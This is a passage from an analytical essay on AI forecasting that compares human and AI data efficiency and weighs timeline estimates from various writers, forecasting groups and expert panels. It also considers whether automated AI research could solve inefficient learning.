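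That is about three human lifetimes of computation at Carlsmith's estimate. A system can waste huge amounts of data and still use computation fairly efficiently.

Leading training runs passed 10²⁴ operations years ago, but none produced a machine that learns like a person. Someone who thinks the complexity of neurons matters could instead argue that this is what we should expect if the true requirement is 10²⁷. But other views also lead us to expect it, because the lifetime total leaves out evolution's search and is enough only for someone who knows how the brain learns.

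### What forecasters infer from the gap

Byrnes guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train and run human-level AI using the undiscovered learning method he expects. He bases this mainly on his view of what the brain computes, and only partly on how efficiently people learn. His guess allows very little computation for complex neurons. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would take more than 300 years to perform 10²⁴, and more than 300,000 years to perform 10²⁷. Byrnes must therefore think that the useful part of the brain's work is far smaller than either total, which fits his comparison of neurons to transistors.

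Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the gap as a sign that general AI is far away. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of general AI by the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000, and later put the chance by the end of 2034 at less than 1 in 5,000. Bouchard counts learning quickly from little data as part of general intelligence.

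Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after 60,000 years of simulated play. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had only 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar would have had more than 2,500 times as much. Knoche reconstructs the program's practice as about 13,300 years, which would make it nearly 600 times as much. Neither comparison includes what people learn outside the game.

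Byrnes has said that the two positions sound compatible, and he is right. Both writers think that current AI lacks something fundamental, but they disagree about how soon someone will find it and how much computing power it will need. Neither the timing nor the computing power can be inferred from the size of the gap.

Knoche attributes most of the gap to earlier experience, small models and the lack of planning, so he sees no need for a wholly new kind of AI. But most of the known ways to save data, such as planning and generating extra text, use more computation for each real example. He therefore expects training general AI to take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best consumer graphics card can provide. He also argues that AI could automate many jobs quickly even if it always needed 100 times as much data as people, because one trained model can run as many copies. People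 would keep the work that changes faster than developers can retrain a model, or that costs more to automate than it pays.

Patel thinks companies can automate common office tasks without closing the gap, but would still bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

The neuroscientists who emphasise complex neurons have been more cautious about predicting dates. Segev's and Poirazi's proposals don't include a date for general AI, and Dettmers's forecast is still the clearest one based on dendrites.

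### Is the bypass working?

Bouchard gave five reasons why more data and computation would not make up for slow learning. A year later, some look much weaker than others.

One gap was that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. That is no longer true. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Nine days later, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. People had not solved these problems, so the models can't have learned the answers from their training data.

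However, mathematics is a field where AI can more easily make up for inefficient learning. Computers can check proofs, so developers can train a model on millions of problems and automatically check each attempt. Much of the relevant work also exists as text. The proofs show that a system can go beyond what people know without learning as efficiently as they do, but not that it can do so where practice is slow or success is hard to judge.

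The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It measures how often AI agents do at least as well as a human professional on freelance projects that clients once paid for. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, while two other leading models scored about 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best system still fails on most projects, but a sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that slow learning stops AI from doing varied work. However, freelance projects have a clear brief and an end point, so results on them are weak evidence about whether an AI system could take over a job in which a person spends months learning from colleagues and mistakes.

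Bouchard also doubted that training could keep growing, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Progress doesn't seem to have required such an increase. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a new record on a broad index of AI capabilities, scoring above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

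Another of the five reasons was that AI couldn't learn from video the way language models learn from text. Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, is a partial counterexample.

Bouchard's best reasons concern work that leaves few records or keeps changing. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for privacy reasons, and important business negotiations happen in private. If a model needs thousands of times as many examples as a person, there may never be enough examples of this work to train it. A worker whose field changes has to adapt after seeing only a few new examples. Models can adapt to what is in their prompts, but lasting learning on the job remains an unsolved problem, and neither the proofs nor the freelance projects test it.

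### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2050

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the bypass to succeed very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is more than general AI requires.

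Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

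They then extrapolated several trends. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated point to late 2027, and its employees' reports of their own productivity point to mid-2028. None of these trends directly measures how much data an AI system needs to learn. If inefficient learning is holding back AI research, progress should eventually slow, but recently it has been faster than expected.

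The forecast depends heavily on one estimate for one company, and the low end of METR's range would imply a much smaller effect. Helping researchers work faster is also easier than replacing them, so the trend could flatten once only the hardest parts of the job remain to be automated. The group has overestimated the pace of progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and later raised that figure to about 75 percent.

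A large panel polled in April and May 2026 gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined general AI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying these medians gives a rough overall chance of 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047 on the same assumption.

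Part of the disagreement comes from the definition. A single occupation could delay the panel's date, and the last one to be automated might well be one with few records to learn from. AI research is at the other extreme, because AI companies can observe every step of the work and test the results on their own computers. AI could therefore automate AI research in 2027 and still take many years to meet the panel's standard. But the definition can't explain the gap between the panel's dates and a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI beating top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

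The panel's recent record is a reason to expect earlier dates than it gave. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it more. For example, the panel's median expert forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. But a year and a half of such errors doesn't show how wrong a forecast for 2050 is, particularly if the remaining jobs are the ones that need efficient learning.

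### Could AI find the missing method?

AI companies hope to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve inefficient learning. This sounds circular if good research requires efficient learning. Researchers have to judge a new technique from a handful of experiments, without textbooks on it.

Forethought, a research organisation, makes the best case that the plan could work. It expects the first AI systems that match human researchers to learn inefficiently from data but make up for it with speed, numbers and knowledge. They would face a "paradigm tax" whenever they invented something new. Today's models understand the transformer from millions of articles and programs written by people, but no such material would exist for a technique that AI invented last week. The AI systems would have to write it, or generate practice problems, before later models could use the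 technique well. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, and would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the time that rapid AI-driven progress would otherwise take.

A reader replied that AI may need roughly human data efficiency before its research can accelerate. Good research depends on taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and researchers in a fast-moving field must keep updating that taste from only a few new results. Recent progress may not have brought AI much closer to that efficiency. Patel thinks most of the progress came from more and better data, and doubts that training has become much more data-efficient.

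However, the search for data-efficient methods suits an inefficient researcher in some ways, because each attempt can be small and the score is easy to measure. One pass through 100 million tokens takes about 10¹⁸ operations for a model like *q0*'s, which has 1.8 billion parameters. The computation that went into Grok 4 would be enough for more than 400,000 experiments of 1,000 passes each. The BabyLM model that an AI research system developed is a small success of the kind the plan requires. The main risk is that a method may work on small models but fail on large ones.

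Reed (2026) raises a different problem in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that the relevant data doesn't exist for most tasks and that even a more efficient learner can't learn without it. The internet is full of advice about negotiation but has few complete records of negotiations, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Reed argues that simulations don't solve this because nobody can simulate what customers or voters want before they reveal it. An AI system confined to a data centre also couldn't tell whether its new learning method worked in the outside world.

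Forethought is more optimistic about that last point, because learning methods transfer better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm was used to train networks for both games. Developers could invent a method using mathematics and programming tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as using accounting software or playing a complicated video game. Similarly, people can learn string theory even though human learning evolved long before it existed.

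Reed's objection is a stronger argument against a sudden leap to expertise in everything than against general AI. A new employee also starts without records of the job and learns by doing it. An AI system that learned as efficiently could do the same and pool what thousands of copies learned. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people in an occupation could record about 300 years of experience in four months. Companies may refuse to share such records, and some skills have only a few practitioners, but these obstacles would only delay automation by the time it takes to gather experience.

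### What should move a forecast

Another discovery that neurons are hard to imitate should barely change forecasts of general AI. If it raised the estimate of the brain's lifetime computation tenfold, the increase would equal only about a year and a half of growth in the computation used for training runs. Proof that dendrites make learning more efficient could be a reason to expect general AI sooner, since developers could add dendrites to their networks. It would be a reason to expect general AI later only if crude versions of dendrites failed and accurate ones needed a very large amount of computation.

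These observations would be good reasons to expect general AI earlier:

- An AI system learns an unfamiliar job over several months, from about as much feedback as a new employee gets, and keeps its older skills.
- Developers need far fewer expert examples to add each new skill.
- A model trained on 100 million words learns to form questions as well as a child does, and the same method still saves data in much larger models.
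- METR or others find that AI is also greatly speeding up research at companies other than Anthropic.

And these would be good reasons to expect it later:

- Scores on freelance work level off while AI keeps improving at mathematics and programming, where it can check its own answers.
- AI research systems do well with established techniques but repeatedly fail to build on the ones they invent.
- The acceleration that METR estimated fades, and 2028 ends without an AI system that can replace the best human researchers.
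- Companies collect large amounts of data on jobs such as therapy or negotiation, but models trained on it still can't cope when the situation changes.
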